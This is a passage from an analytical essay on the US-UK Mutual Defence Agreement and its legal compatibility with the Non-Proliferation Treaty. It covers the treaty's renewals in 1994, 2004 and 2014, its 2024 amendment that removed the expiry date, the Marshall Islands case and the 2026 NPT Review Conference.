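In 2021 the government reversed course. It raised the ceiling to 260 warheads, 44 per cent above the figure it had promised in 2010, and stopped publishing the number that were operationally available. The UK government's *National Report on Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, from the same year, stated that nuclear risks were "getting worse". The ceiling is higher than the estimated stockpile, which NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts at about 225 warheads. But Britain had presented the lower ceiling to other states as a disarmament measure, and it withdrew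 that promise before the deadline.

Singh and Chinkin had anticipated this kind of reversal in 2005. They borrowed an idea from the UN committee that oversees the covenant on economic and social rights, which requires states to realise those rights progressively. The committee allows deliberate backward steps only after the most careful consideration and with full justification. Singh and Chinkin thought the "systematic and progressive efforts" promised in 2000 likewise ruled out such steps. The analogy is imperfect, because a government may need its rivals' agreement to disarm but can usually build schools without it. Even under the committee's test, Britain could try to justify the increase by pointing to Russia. The argument is stronger against the 2021 ceiling than against the MDA, since renewing an existing agreement does not reverse anything.

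Article VI is mainly about negotiation, however, and the record on that is thin. Singh and Chinkin's 2004 advice did not examine Britain's negotiating record. It quoted official enthusiasm for the weapons programme but no occasion on which Britain had refused to negotiate. Since then, Britain has stayed away from the 2017 UN negotiations that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It says it wants talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but it wants them in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since 1996.

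In 2009 Britain also set up the P5 Process, a forum in which the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their duties under the NPT. Britain says in the 2025 draft report that the forum is not a format for negotiating "substantive, binding risk reduction mechanisms", let alone disarmament. Britain's most practical contribution may be its technical work on verification. In 2017 it hosted what it describes as the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament, and it completed another with Norway, Sweden and the United States in late 2024. Any future disarmament treaty would need that work, but the work does not amount to negotiating one.

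Britain can fairly say that it has the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and cannot force the others to negotiate. A state can act in good faith and still fail, but Article VI requires it to pursue negotiations, and reports on transparency, verification and risk reduction do not show that Britain has done so. The same complaint could be made even if Britain designed and built every part of its warheads at home.

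### What a material breach would entail

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach of a treaty is "material" only if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The International Court of Justice has accepted this rule as customary law, so it also applies to the NPT.

Britain has plainly not repudiated the NPT, so it is in material breach only if it has violated an essential provision. The 2004 advice called Articles I and VI essential but did not say that renewing the MDA would be a material breach. The 2005 opinion did say that replacing Trident would be one. That conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds, because the definition depends on how important the provision is, not on how serious the violation is. If states accepted the treaty partly in return for Article VI, any real violation of that article might qualify, though proving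 a violation would be hard.

A material breach by Britain would have awkward consequences for everyone. Under Article 60, all the other parties could unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the NPT, either between themselves and Britain or altogether. That would require the agreement of the United States, which is most unlikely to vote to punish Britain for accepting American help. Article 60 also lets a single party suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. A non-nuclear-weapon state could try to use that rule as an excuse to build a bomb.

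Singh and Chinkin wanted neither result. They wrote that "performance and compliance are what is required", not termination. The ordinary law of state responsibility supports them, since it requires a state that is breaking an obligation to stop and, where appropriate, to give assurances that it will not do so again. The obvious remedy for a failure to negotiate is to negotiate. It is less clear that Britain would also have to end the MDA, unless a court accepted that the agreement itself made disarmament impossible or unlikely.

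### Why the Marshall Islands' case ended without an answer

The International Court of Justice had a chance to settle much of this in April 2014, when the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine states with nuclear weapons. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not agree to take part. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had breached Article VI by failing to pursue negotiations, opposing other states' efforts to start them, and improving its nuclear forces. A judgment on the last claim would have borne closely on the central question in the dispute over the MDA.

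Britain objected that there was no legal dispute between the two countries for the Court to decide. The Marshall Islands had never raised the complaint with Britain before suing, and it relied mainly on two public statements. At a UN meeting in September 2013, its foreign minister had urged the nuclear powers to do more to meet their responsibilities. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, it had said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations.

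In October 2016 the Court held that a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or must have known, that the applicant positively opposed its views. Neither statement had singled out Britain or specified what it was doing wrong, and Britain had not attended the Nayarit conference. The judges also declined to treat the lawsuit itself as creating the dispute.

The judges split eight to eight on whether a dispute existed, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote broke the tie. At least one of the eight who found a dispute, Judge Peter Tomka, would still have dismissed the claim. He thought the Court could not judge Britain's conduct in disarmament talks without examining the positions of the other nuclear powers, which were absent from the case. His objection would affect any future case about Article VI, including one about the MDA, because it may be impossible to say that one party to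 a negotiation is at fault without considering what the others would have accepted.

Britain has since narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so another lawsuit of this kind is very unlikely to succeed. A second advisory opinion remains possible, because the General Assembly can request one without British consent. Johnson reported that Miguel Marin Bosch, who led Mexico's delegation to the 1995 NPT conference, suggested in 2004 that the Court might advise on the MDA. No such request followed.

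### The 2026 Review Conference

Without a court ruling, a consensus at a Review Conference would be the closest thing to an authoritative judgement on compliance. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran rejected it. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the draft for adoption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

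The successive drafts are more informative about Article VI than the conference's failure to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. The first included criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply a right to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. The last draft contained neither. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons.

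Britain was ready to support the final draft, according to a parliamentary forum summary by British Pugwash (2026), a group concerned with science and international security. That draft asked the nuclear-weapon states only for "constructive dialogue", which might help future arms control discussions. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to pursue negotiations and, on the Court's reading, to conclude them. If the criticism of modernisation had stayed in the draft and won consensus, opponents of the MDA could have cited an agreed text against the development of Astraea. The parties adopted no text, so the removal of that criticism does not show that they think modernisation is lawful.

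The failure of the 2026 conference also leaves the earlier promises in place. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the final draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Those decisions did not depend on being reaffirmed, however, as Singh and Chinkin had argued after the failed conference of 2005. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told reporters when the 2026 conference closed that the treaty's legal obligations remained. But the parties last agreed on a review of Article VI in 2010, before Britain raised its warhead ceiling.

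Neither the UN account nor Flatoff and Kimball's report mentions any state raising the MDA. The arguments about nuclear cooperation concerned American weapons in allied countries and possible new arrangements similar to these. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a text calling on the states concerned to end nuclear sharing and extended deterrence (the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons) and to bring home all the weapons they had deployed abroad. Several Western European governments replied that their arrangements complied with the letter of the NPT. An expression of concern about nuclear sharing appeared in the first draft but not the last.

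Iran made the broadest accusation. Its representative said that the United States, Britain, France and the states under their nuclear protection were committing a "manifest violation" of their obligations by refusing to eliminate their arsenals. If that were correct, the MDA would be unlawful almost by definition, since it exists to support one of those arsenals. But Iran was reading Article VI as a duty to disarm, which even Singh and Chinkin did not claim it was.

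Britain itself had brought up the MDA in the 2025 draft report, which described its nuclear cooperation with the United States, France and NATO as "fully in line" with the NPT. The report gave no reasons specific to Article VI. At the conference, the minister Stephen Doughty repeated in *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace* that Britain was fully committed to its obligations.

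On the day before the conference ended, Britain, France and the United States jointly encouraged all five nuclear-weapon states to begin multilateral talks on strategic stability, meaning how to keep their rivalry from leading to nuclear war. This is the best evidence of British willingness to negotiate. China had already said it had no interest in the American proposal for such talks, which it considered an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal. China's refusal supports Britain's claim that Britain cannot make progress alone. But the three governments were proposing transparency and measures to reduce risk, which fall short of negotiations to eliminate weapons.

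Under the final draft, the next Review Conference, in 2031, would also have held structured discussions of the reports that nuclear-weapon states submit about their own compliance. Other governments could have used these discussions to ask Britain how the MDA fits with Article VI. The United States tried to save the draft's paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected, and the conference did not adopt them.

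## The expiry clause and the renewals of 2004 and 2014

Singh and Chinkin wrote their advice in July 2004 because part of the MDA was about to expire. Until 2024, Article III bis, which covers weapon parts and nuclear materials, had an end date, and the United States and Britain signed an amendment to extend it whenever that date approached. Each time, both states, already bound by the NPT, had to decide again whether to continue the transfers, and their legislatures had a chance to object.

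### What could expire

The agreement signed in 1958 had no end date. CND's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* traces the deadline to a 1959 amendment, which allowed transfers of nuclear materials and equipment only until a set date. The two governments then repeatedly extended that date. The Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004) lists the later amendments that Britain had published by then, in 1969, 1970, 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1995. The spacing fits extensions of about five years at first and ten years from the mid-1980s.

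Ministers said little about why the permission was temporary. In 1994 the Labour MP Llew Smith asked the Foreign Office why it proposed to extend Article III bis and how it had settled on ten years. According to Hansard's *Atomic energy*, the minister, David Davis, replied only that he would write to Smith. Davis later told the Commons that the article needed periodic amendment to ensure its "continuing relevance and validity".

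Under Article XII, the agreement remains in force until both states agree to end it, but both supporters and critics often spoke as if the whole agreement were about to end. A Foreign Office minister, Denis MacShane, told MPs in April 2004 that the agreement "requires renewal every 10 years", according to Hansard (2004). That summer the Arms Control Association reported that it would expire in December unless both countries ratified the amendment.

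The date appeared only in paragraphs A to D of Article III bis, as the 2014 text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials shows. If the date had passed without a renewal, the United States could no longer have used the agreement to send Britain non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, or plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium for British warheads. Britain could no longer have used it to send materials and equipment to the United States.

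In a 1994 Commons debate, the Labour MP Alan Simpson said that over the previous ten years Britain had acquired tritium gas reservoirs, timers, velocity sensors, and the switches, relays, cables and batteries used to fuse, fire and make safe its weapons (Hansard, 1994). He also quoted American estimates of the materials to be exchanged each year until the end of 1994, which included 500 kilograms of natural or depleted uranium and 100 kilograms of thorium. The American authorities had deleted the figure for plutonium.

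Most of the agreement would have continued after a lapse. The two states could still have exchanged warhead designs under Article II, and the United States could still have sold Britain submarine reactors and their fuel under Article III. The limits on how a recipient may use material it already holds had no end date either, and nothing in Article III bis required anyone to send material back. Britain would, however, have lost its supply of American parts and tritium. The minister who defended the 2014 renewal said Britain could have replaced the American material and equipment with its own, at significant extra expense. If so, a lapse would not have ended the British programme.

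In its explanatory memorandum of 2004, which the Acronym Institute reproduced, the British government blurred this distinction. It correctly stated that only Article III bis was due to expire, but it also warned that without the 1958 agreement the United States could not share nuclear technology with Britain at all. That was true, but the agreement as a whole was not expiring. An MP who read the memorandum quickly might have thought that rejecting the amendment would end all nuclear cooperation.

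Under Article XII, either state may end the exchange of information under Article II by giving a year's notice, but it needs the other's consent to end the rest of the agreement. The consent requirement makes little practical difference to parts and materials, because neither state has to supply them unless it agrees to a shipment.

### Whether a renewal counts as a later treaty

Renewal matters to the critics' legal case because it would make the MDA a later treaty than the NPT. In their advice, which the Acronym Institute published, Singh and Chinkin started from a letter to Simpson in which a House of Commons Library clerk described the 1994 amendment as "a treaty itself". They reasoned that if the amendment was a new treaty under British procedure, it was also one in international law.

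They did not apply the same reasoning to the NPT, which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995. Article X(2) of the NPT provided for that decision, so the parties were continuing an existing treaty under its own terms. The MDA has no provision for renewal, and changing its expiry date required a new agreement between the two governments.

Two states that sign and ratify an amendment have made a treaty, whatever it is called in Parliament, so this argument is correct up to a point. But the 2004 treaty only changed a date, and the 2014 amendment is, under its own terms, "an integral part" of the existing agreement. The argument therefore applies most naturally to the transfers of parts and materials that a renewal authorised for another ten years. It is much harder to apply to exchanges of warhead designs under Article II, which would have continued without a renewal.

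If the NPT is the later treaty, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention gives it priority, as critics would wish. If the renewed MDA is the later treaty, it would prevail between the United States and Britain under the article's fourth paragraph. But the NPT would still govern what each of them owes to other NPT parties, such as Mexico, which never agreed to the MDA. The two states cannot reduce those obligations by agreement between themselves.

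Singh and Chinkin therefore turned to Article 41, which governs when some parties to a multilateral treaty may modify it among themselves. They may do so if the treaty provides for it. Otherwise, they may do so only if the treaty does not prohibit the change, the change does not affect the other parties' rights and obligations, and it does not depart from a provision in a way that would defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A renewal that authorised transfers forbidden by the NPT would not meet these conditions.

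The weakest part of the argument is its first step, that the treaties share a subject matter, as Article 30 requires. Singh and Chinkin admitted that this was "not clear". They cited Ian Sinclair, an authority on the Vienna Convention, who thought the requirement should be read strictly and would not be met by a general treaty that only indirectly affects a provision of an earlier one. They replied that both treaties concern nuclear weapons and security, though from different directions, and that Mexico seemed to take this view in 1995.

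That answer is reasonable for transfers, since Article I of the NPT and Article V of the MDA both forbid handing over weapons. It is much less convincing for disarmament, because the MDA contains nothing about negotiations. But the two lawyers based their case against renewal on Article VI, the disarmament article, where the rules on successive treaties fit least well.

Article 41 applies only to agreements that modify a multilateral treaty, although they need not share its subject. The MDA does not purport to change what the NPT means or requires. The two governments say they are complying with the NPT, not that they have agreed to an exception from it.

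It is also uncertain whether either article binds the United States, which is not a party to the Vienna Convention. Singh and Chinkin acknowledged that the International Court of Justice had not decided whether the provisions on successive treaties reflect customary law. They relied instead on the view of Ian Brownlie, a respected scholar, that the convention's newer rules are presumptive evidence of emerging general law.

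The MDA has to be compatible with the NPT whichever treaty came first, but the renewals still have some significance for Article VI. In 2004 the two governments could not say they were merely carrying out a commitment made in 1958, because the transfers would have stopped without a new decision.

### The precedent of 1994

The two governments signed the previous renewal in Washington on 23 May 1994, according to Chamberlain and colleagues, but Britain did not put it before Parliament until 21 October. Davis later explained in Hansard (1995) that American procedure required the amendment to lie before Congress for 90 days. That explains why Congress received it early, but not why Parliament had to wait five months. Simpson said he had heard that the Foreign Office had lost the amendment.

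At the time, Parliament's role depended on the Ponsonby Rule, a custom dating from 1924. The government normally laid a treaty before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying it, but it did not have to hold a debate. Simpson obtained a debate anyway, which began at 1.56 am on 15 December 1994, during an all-night sitting on a spending bill.

Besides changing the date, the amendment added a paragraph requiring both countries to keep adequate accounts of transferred nuclear material. The Labour MP Jim Cousins noticed that it also replaced "provide" with "arrange for" in a passage on the supply of materials and services. He asked whether private companies could now take part, but Davis did not answer.

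Simpson argued that the agreement put Britain in breach of Articles I and VI of the NPT. Davis spent most of his reply on parliamentary procedure and the value of deterrence. Andrew Bennett, another Labour MP, protested that Davis had left questions about the NPT unanswered with 15 minutes of the debate remaining. Davis had at least delayed ratification until the House had discussed the amendment. The amendment came into force on 23 December, eight days before the deadline, according to Hansard (1995).

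### The 2004 renewal

The only operative provision of the published amendment of 14 June 2004 replaced "2004" with "2014" throughout Article III bis. President George W. Bush sent the amendment to Congress the same day. In his message, he disclosed that the two governments had also revised text, mainly in the Security Annex, to match current rules on personnel and physical security. The British memorandum did not mention these revisions.

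American law required Bush to make a formal finding about the transfers, and he determined that they would promote the common defence and security and would not put it at unreasonable risk. He cited the two countries' close past cooperation and Britain's commitment of its nuclear forces to NATO. Neither his message nor his accompanying memorandum mentioned the NPT. Nor did the British memorandum, although it stated that the scientific collaboration was consistent with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and "other legal obligations".

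Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress had 60 legislative days to object. The Arms Control Association reported that by mid-August Congress had not objected and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had scheduled no hearings. Neither the American nor the British procedure, then, guaranteed a debate. But Congress received the president's written findings and a summary from the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. President Carter had also sent it a classified analysis with an earlier amendment in 1979. Simpson requested the technical annex to that amendment under American freedom of information law and received nine pages, blank except for three titles.

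The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), which published the study by Chamberlain and colleagues in June 2004, wrote to Peter Hain, the Leader of the Commons, in December 2003 and again in February 2004 to ask for a debate. It received no reply to either letter. Hain did answer Simpson in March. He agreed that nuclear cooperation with the United States "fully" merited scrutiny, but would not promise government time to debate the renewal of a long-standing agreement that required no change to British law.

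The study recommended a debate on three grounds: the agreement's cost, its influence on future weapons and its compatibility with the NPT. Cost mattered because treaties with direct financial implications need Parliament's assent. Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, said that neither the agreement nor the amendment committed Britain to spend anything. Simpson had already disputed this reasoning in 1994, comparing the MDA to a hire purchase agreement, which costs nothing to sign but becomes expensive once the goods arrive. He was right that cooperation costs money, but the government's constitutional argument was stronger because the agreement does not oblige Britain to buy anything.

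Parliament had another way to get a debate. In 2000 the government had promised that it would normally allow a debate on any treaty raising major political, military or diplomatic issues if the relevant select committee and the Liaison Committee asked for one. The Defence Committee's clerk told BASIC in January 2004 that the committee was likely to examine the amendment, but according to BASIC's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement Renewal 2014*, the committee never asked for a debate. MPs therefore share some responsibility for the lack of scrutiny.

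The government addressed the NPT in the House of Lords on 22 June, the day after laying the amendment. Lord Bach, a defence minister, said that movements under the MDA did not involve nuclear weapons or explosive devices and so did not contravene the treaty, according to Hansard (2004). When Lord Archer, a Labour peer, asked about the duty to negotiate disarmament, Bach pointed to the weapons Britain had given up since 1992. He also denied "emphatically" that the government was trying to avoid proper scrutiny.

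Critics have since misreported another of Bach's remarks. Lord Astor asked whether the government should continue to keep the agreement's confidential intelligence contents from Parliament. Bach agreed that it should, because such information could help other states to build nuclear weapons. BASIC's *What’s behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?* states instead that he said debating the treaty in Parliament "might well assist proliferation".

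Two days later Llew Smith put down a motion, signed by 51 MPs, calling for a debate before ratification. The motion relied on Article I, which was weaker ground than Article VI. Singh and Chinkin's argument about Article VI came too late to help. They dated their advice 20 July, and Johnson reported its release on 26 July, four days after MPs were due to leave for the summer.

An internal Ministry of Defence paper from the 2004 renewal, released ten years later, gives another reason for the government's reluctance. It warned that some people would use a debate to raise the possible replacement of Trident, the future of the Atomic Weapons Establishment and "our obligations under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty". The left-wing website Counterfire quoted the passage in 2014.

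The paper weakens Bach's denial and makes Hain's explanation look incomplete. The ministry expected a debate to spread to larger questions that it preferred not to discuss, rather than thinking the renewal too routine to debate. This does not show that officials thought the renewal unlawful, since they could have expected awkward questions and still believed they had good answers.

### What changed in the 2014 text

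The Guardian's *UK to step up collaboration with US over nuclear warheads* (2014) reported in June that documents released under freedom of information law showed closer cooperation on warhead design. It said the renewal would confirm this cooperation. The two governments signed the amendment in Washington on 22 July.

The 2014 amendment moved the four deadlines in Article III bis to 31 December 2024. It also added a paragraph to the preamble reaffirming that the spread of atomic weapons technology, "potentially including State and sub-State actors", endangers both countries. The new wording reflects concern about terrorists as well as governments. It places no limit on transfers between the United States and Britain, but it gives critics a good debating point, because the two governments warned against the spread of weapons technology in the same document that extended their own exchange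 of it.

The provisions at the centre of the legal dispute stayed almost the same. The 2014 text still contains both purposes that Singh and Chinkin had quoted from the 1994 version, and the description of the secret information to be exchanged under Article II, which Simpson had read out in 1994. In 1958, the article on submarines provided for the sale of one complete propulsion plant. By 2014 it had been broadened to cover more than one plant, with spare parts, replacement cores and fuel.

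A minister told MPs that Britain was not using the amendments to upgrade Trident. That was accurate, because none of the new wording authorised a better weapon. But extending Article III bis preserved the permission to transfer parts and materials for weapon development, which could include developing a better weapon.

### Parliament and the 2014 renewal

President Obama sent a message to Congress on 24 July approving the renewal. CND records that Jeremy Corbyn, then a Labour backbencher, cited the message in the Commons on 10 September, arguing that if Congress could debate the agreement, so could Parliament. He later said that Congress had to debate, vote on and approve the agreement. This overstated Congress's role, since under American procedure an amendment can go ahead if Congress does not object.

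Corbyn also underestimated Parliament's new powers. He said ministers could still use the royal prerogative, the executive's inherited power to make treaties, to override Parliament. But this was the first MDA renewal since the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRaG) turned the 21-day custom into law. The Commons could now vote against ratification and, by repeating the vote, block it indefinitely. The Lords could only make the government explain why it wished to proceed. However, opponents could not easily use the Commons' new power, because the Act did not require the government to find time for a debate or a vote.

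Corbyn had put down a motion on 19 June calling for a debate. UK Parliament's *Debate on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2014) shows that the motion cited Articles I and VI and that 21 MPs signed it. The government laid the amendment before Parliament on 16 October. On 3 November Caroline Lucas, the Green MP, proposed a motion stating simply that the amendment "should not be ratified". UK Parliament's *Us-Uk Mutual Defence Agreement* (2014) records 57 signatures. If the Commons had passed such a motion within the 21 sitting days, ratification would have stopped, at least for a time.

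MPs held a debate on 6 November in Westminster Hall, a second chamber for Commons debates, after Corbyn and the Conservative MP Julian Lewis, who supported nuclear weapons, jointly asked the Backbench Business Committee for one. The form of the debate ruled out a vote on the amendment, and Corbyn complained about this in his opening speech (Hansard, 2014). He quoted Singh and Chinkin's conclusion and asked the minister how the agreement could be compatible with the NPT.

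The minister gave three reasons why it complied with Article I. Britain did not receive nuclear weapons or devices under the MDA. The MDA forbade the transfer of weapons. Article I referred in particular to transfers from nuclear-weapon states to non-nuclear-weapon states, but both parties to the MDA were nuclear-weapon states.

The government had a good legal argument, but its minister stated it badly. His first two reasons are sound, but he understated Britain's imports, describing them as technical know-how and "some non-lethal elements, such as propulsion systems", and did not mention in this answer that Article III bis also covers plutonium and highly enriched uranium for use in weapons. His third reason is true only of the assistance clause, not the transfer clause.

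On Article VI, he cited the cuts in British warheads from a peak of about 460 in the late 1970s, British support for the test-ban treaty, and British support for talks, which he said Pakistan was blocking, on ending the production of fissile material for weapons. These were reasonable examples of restraint and diplomacy, but he did not answer the lawyers' claim that renewing the MDA was itself inconsistent with disarmament.

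He also disclosed that Britain had to order some items for its next missile submarines before Parliament's main decision on them, due in 2016, and that some of these items would be transferred under the MDA. Construction of the submarines and their reactors had not begun, but the renewal helped prepare for a programme that MPs had not finally approved.

Lewis thought opponents were using the MDA and the NPT to achieve indirectly what they could not win in elections or parliamentary votes. That may explain some of the campaign's tactics, but it does not affect whether the legal argument is correct. The Labour spokesman also supported the renewal, partly because sharing a common design had saved Britain an estimated £500 million. With both main parties in favour, the government would almost certainly have won a vote, so the questions it would have faced were a greater risk to it than the result.

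BASIC quotes Hugh Chalmers and Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research body, who found little sign in 2013 that legal objections had restrained Britain's nuclear cooperation. They expected ministers to consider the NPT before expanding that cooperation, though. The two renewals support the first finding, since neither government visibly gave up any kind of transfer in response to the objections.

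### Which renewals Parliament debated

Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords in October 2024 that the amendments of 1994, 2004 and 2014 "were not subject to debate in Parliament", according to Hansard. That is true only of the 2004 amendment, which neither House debated, although peers put a few questions to Bach. The Commons debated the 1994 amendment in the early hours of 15 December that year and, according to UK Parliament's *MPs debated US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2014), debated the agreement again on 6 November 2014, before ratification.

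Goldsmith may have meant that Parliament had never held a full debate in government time. Backbenchers obtained both Commons debates, and neither led to a vote on the amendment. He also said that no select committee had reported on any of the three.

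## The 2024 amendment that removed the expiry date

In 2024 the United States and Britain removed the expiry date from Article III bis instead of extending it again. Transfers of weapon parts and nuclear materials can now continue indefinitely, and neither legislature has a fixed date for reconsidering whether they should.

### What the amendment changed

The most important change is in Article 5 of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), which deletes "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) prints the old and new versions of paragraph C, on enriched uranium. Under the old version, the United States supplied it "at such times prior to December 31, 2024"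 as the two states agreed. The new version omits the date. The amendment deletes the same phrase from paragraphs A, B and D, so the change also covers warhead parts, plutonium, tritium and whatever Britain sends in return.

The amendment also rewrote the article on information. The 2014 text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, covered classified information, sensitive nuclear technology and controlled nuclear information. The new Article II adds unclassified information that a government restricts, and export-controlled technical data and technology. It also states that the permitted purposes include the security of the weapons laboratories and factories, and "nuclear threat reduction", which includes keeping nuclear materials away from terrorists.

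Official accounts differ on whether the amendment widened the agreement. Biden's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (2024) says that the amendment "clarifies" what the two states may exchange. According to Hansard, Lord Coaker, the defence minister who defended it in the Lords, spoke of both clarification and a wish to "broaden the types of information exchanged". "Broaden" is closer to the text, which names categories that the 2014 version did not. The practical effect may be small, since Article V already left the two states free to share restricted information under other arrangements.

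The 2014 text allowed only the United States to supply naval reactors, only for submarines, and allowed fuel only for plants that had come from America. The new Article III lets either state supply the other, covers all naval vessels and allows fuel for any naval reactor, whoever built it. When Lord Fox asked what the change was meant to achieve, Pitt-Rashid, for the Ministry of Defence, replied that it was about "future-proofing" (House of Lords International Agreements Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). A more hopeful view, published in Defense One (2026), is that Britain's technical contribution to the American nuclear navy now has room to grow.

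Lord Etherton noticed that the new article lets a state name other "persons" to receive naval technology. He asked whether this was new and whether it raised security issues, and Pitt-Rashid did not know. The 2014 text already allowed sales to persons designated by the British government, but the new article also lets the United States designate recipients.

The amendment ended Britain's duty to indemnify the United States against any damage or injury, including claims by third parties, arising from a transferred submarine reactor or its fuel once these had left American territory. Instead, the state that receives an item gives up its own claims against the supplier, except claims under a contract. This waiver covers everything transferred under the MDA, so Britain could not sue the American government over a faulty warhead part unless a contract gave it the right.

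A new paragraph in Article XII requires the two states to settle disagreements "through mutual consultations without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms", so neither can take the other to a court or an arbitrator over the MDA. This takes no rights from other NPT parties, which never had any under the MDA and would base any complaint on the NPT. But if the two governments disagreed about whether a finished plutonium pit was material or a weapon, no outside body would decide, and the public might never learn the outcome.

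### From signature to entry into force

Karen Pierce, the British ambassador, and Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, signed the amendment in Washington on 25 July 2024. The British government laid it before Parliament the next day, and President Biden sent it to Congress on 29 July. Parliament's period for objecting ended on 23 October, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Washington on 25 July 2024, to the Agreement* (2024). The amendment came into force on 14 November, after both governments confirmed that they had completed their domestic procedures.

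That was nearly seven weeks before the old deadline, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election and about two months before he took office. Lord Hannay had earlier asked Pitt-Rashid whether ratification would be complete before the Biden administration and the sitting Congress ended in January. Pitt-Rashid said that, in his personal judgement, it would.

### How either state can now leave

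| Part of the MDA | How it could end before the amendment | How it can end now |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article II) | By mutual consent, or by one state on a year's notice | Unchanged |
| Naval reactors and fuel (Article III) | By mutual consent | Unchanged |
| Weapon parts and nuclear materials (Article III bis) | Automatically on 31 December 2024 unless both states renewed it, or earlier by mutual consent | By mutual consent |

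Either state can use its right to give notice only "at certain times", according to a Nuclear Information Service report quoted by the Arms Control Association. Oddly, either state can still end the exchange of warhead designs without the other's permission, but neither can formally end the arrangement for supplying switches and cables.

Lord Verdirame, an international lawyer who had represented Britain against the Marshall Islands, welcomed the deletion. In the Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), he called the expiry clause "rather out of place", arguing that ending the cooperation would always have required agreement and a staged process. That fairly describes most of the MDA, but not Article III bis, which would have lapsed on the due date without agreement or stages if either government had declined to sign a renewal.

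The amendment lists duties that continue after the MDA ends, but it does not set out the staged process he thought it did. Each state must still protect what it has received, account for nuclear material and respect the limits on transfers to third countries, so Britain could not give American designs to France immediately after termination. The amendment contains no timetable for winding down transfers and does not require either state to return parts or materials.

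One of the continuing duties could cause a dispute if the two countries parted on bad terms. Article V(C) limits the recipient to using what it received for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless the MDA specifically authorises another use. The United States might argue that British warheads containing American parts no longer served a mutual interest. Britain could reply that the MDA had specifically authorised using the parts in weapons, but the agreement provides no court to settle the dispute.

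Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) describes the extended agreement as having clauses that make it difficult to terminate. The main obstacle, the need for mutual consent, is not new, but it mattered less for parts and materials when either government could wait for the provisions covering them to expire. The general law of treaties provides a few other ways to end an agreement. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, for example, a material breach by one party to a bilateral treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it, but a government that had merely changed its mind could not use that rule.

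The United States could stop agreeing to shipments, or conclude that they had become too risky, and leave the MDA formally in force. The current text, as compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, still makes transfers under Article III bis depend on terms "as may be agreed", and under Article I the supplier still judges the risk to itself. Congress could also change American law, with which all American cooperation must comply. Article I applies only while both states belong to an arrangement for their mutual defence, so the duty to cooperate would end if the United States left NATO and nothing replaced it.

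So the amendment makes the legal authority for transfers permanent without guaranteeing Britain any supplies.

### The leverage that a renewal date gave

Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) told the Financial Times it was good news that Britain need not worry about a future American administration "using a future renewal of the treaty as leverage". RUSI reproduced his remarks in *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024).

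Another ten-year extension would have expired at the end of 2034, when Britain should be preparing to bring its new Astraea warhead into service. An American president could then have asked for something in return for signing a further extension, and put pressure on Britain simply by delaying as the deadline approached. Britain could in theory have done the same, but delay would have been less useful to it because it receives more than it sends.

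Lord Boateng asked Pitt-Rashid about a future president who objected to subsidising Britain. Pitt-Rashid said that each country subsidised the other to some extent but accepted that the net benefit went to Britain. He said any change would be a matter for "future diplomatic negotiation".

Chalmers was right about the renewal date, but a president who wanted better terms would still have other ways to apply pressure. He could refuse a shipment at any time, although interrupting a working arrangement is politically harder than letting one expire. He could also use Britain's need to send its Trident missiles to the United States every few years for scheduled maintenance, which the amendment does not affect.

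David Cullen, the director of the Nuclear Information Service, told the Financial Times that the amendment provides "a permanent underpin" for modernising the British deterrent and locks in cooperation over AUKUS. "Locks in" is a slight overstatement, because either state could easily withhold its agreement. But programmes that take decades are easier to plan without a legal deadline partway through.

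### Scrutiny in Washington and London

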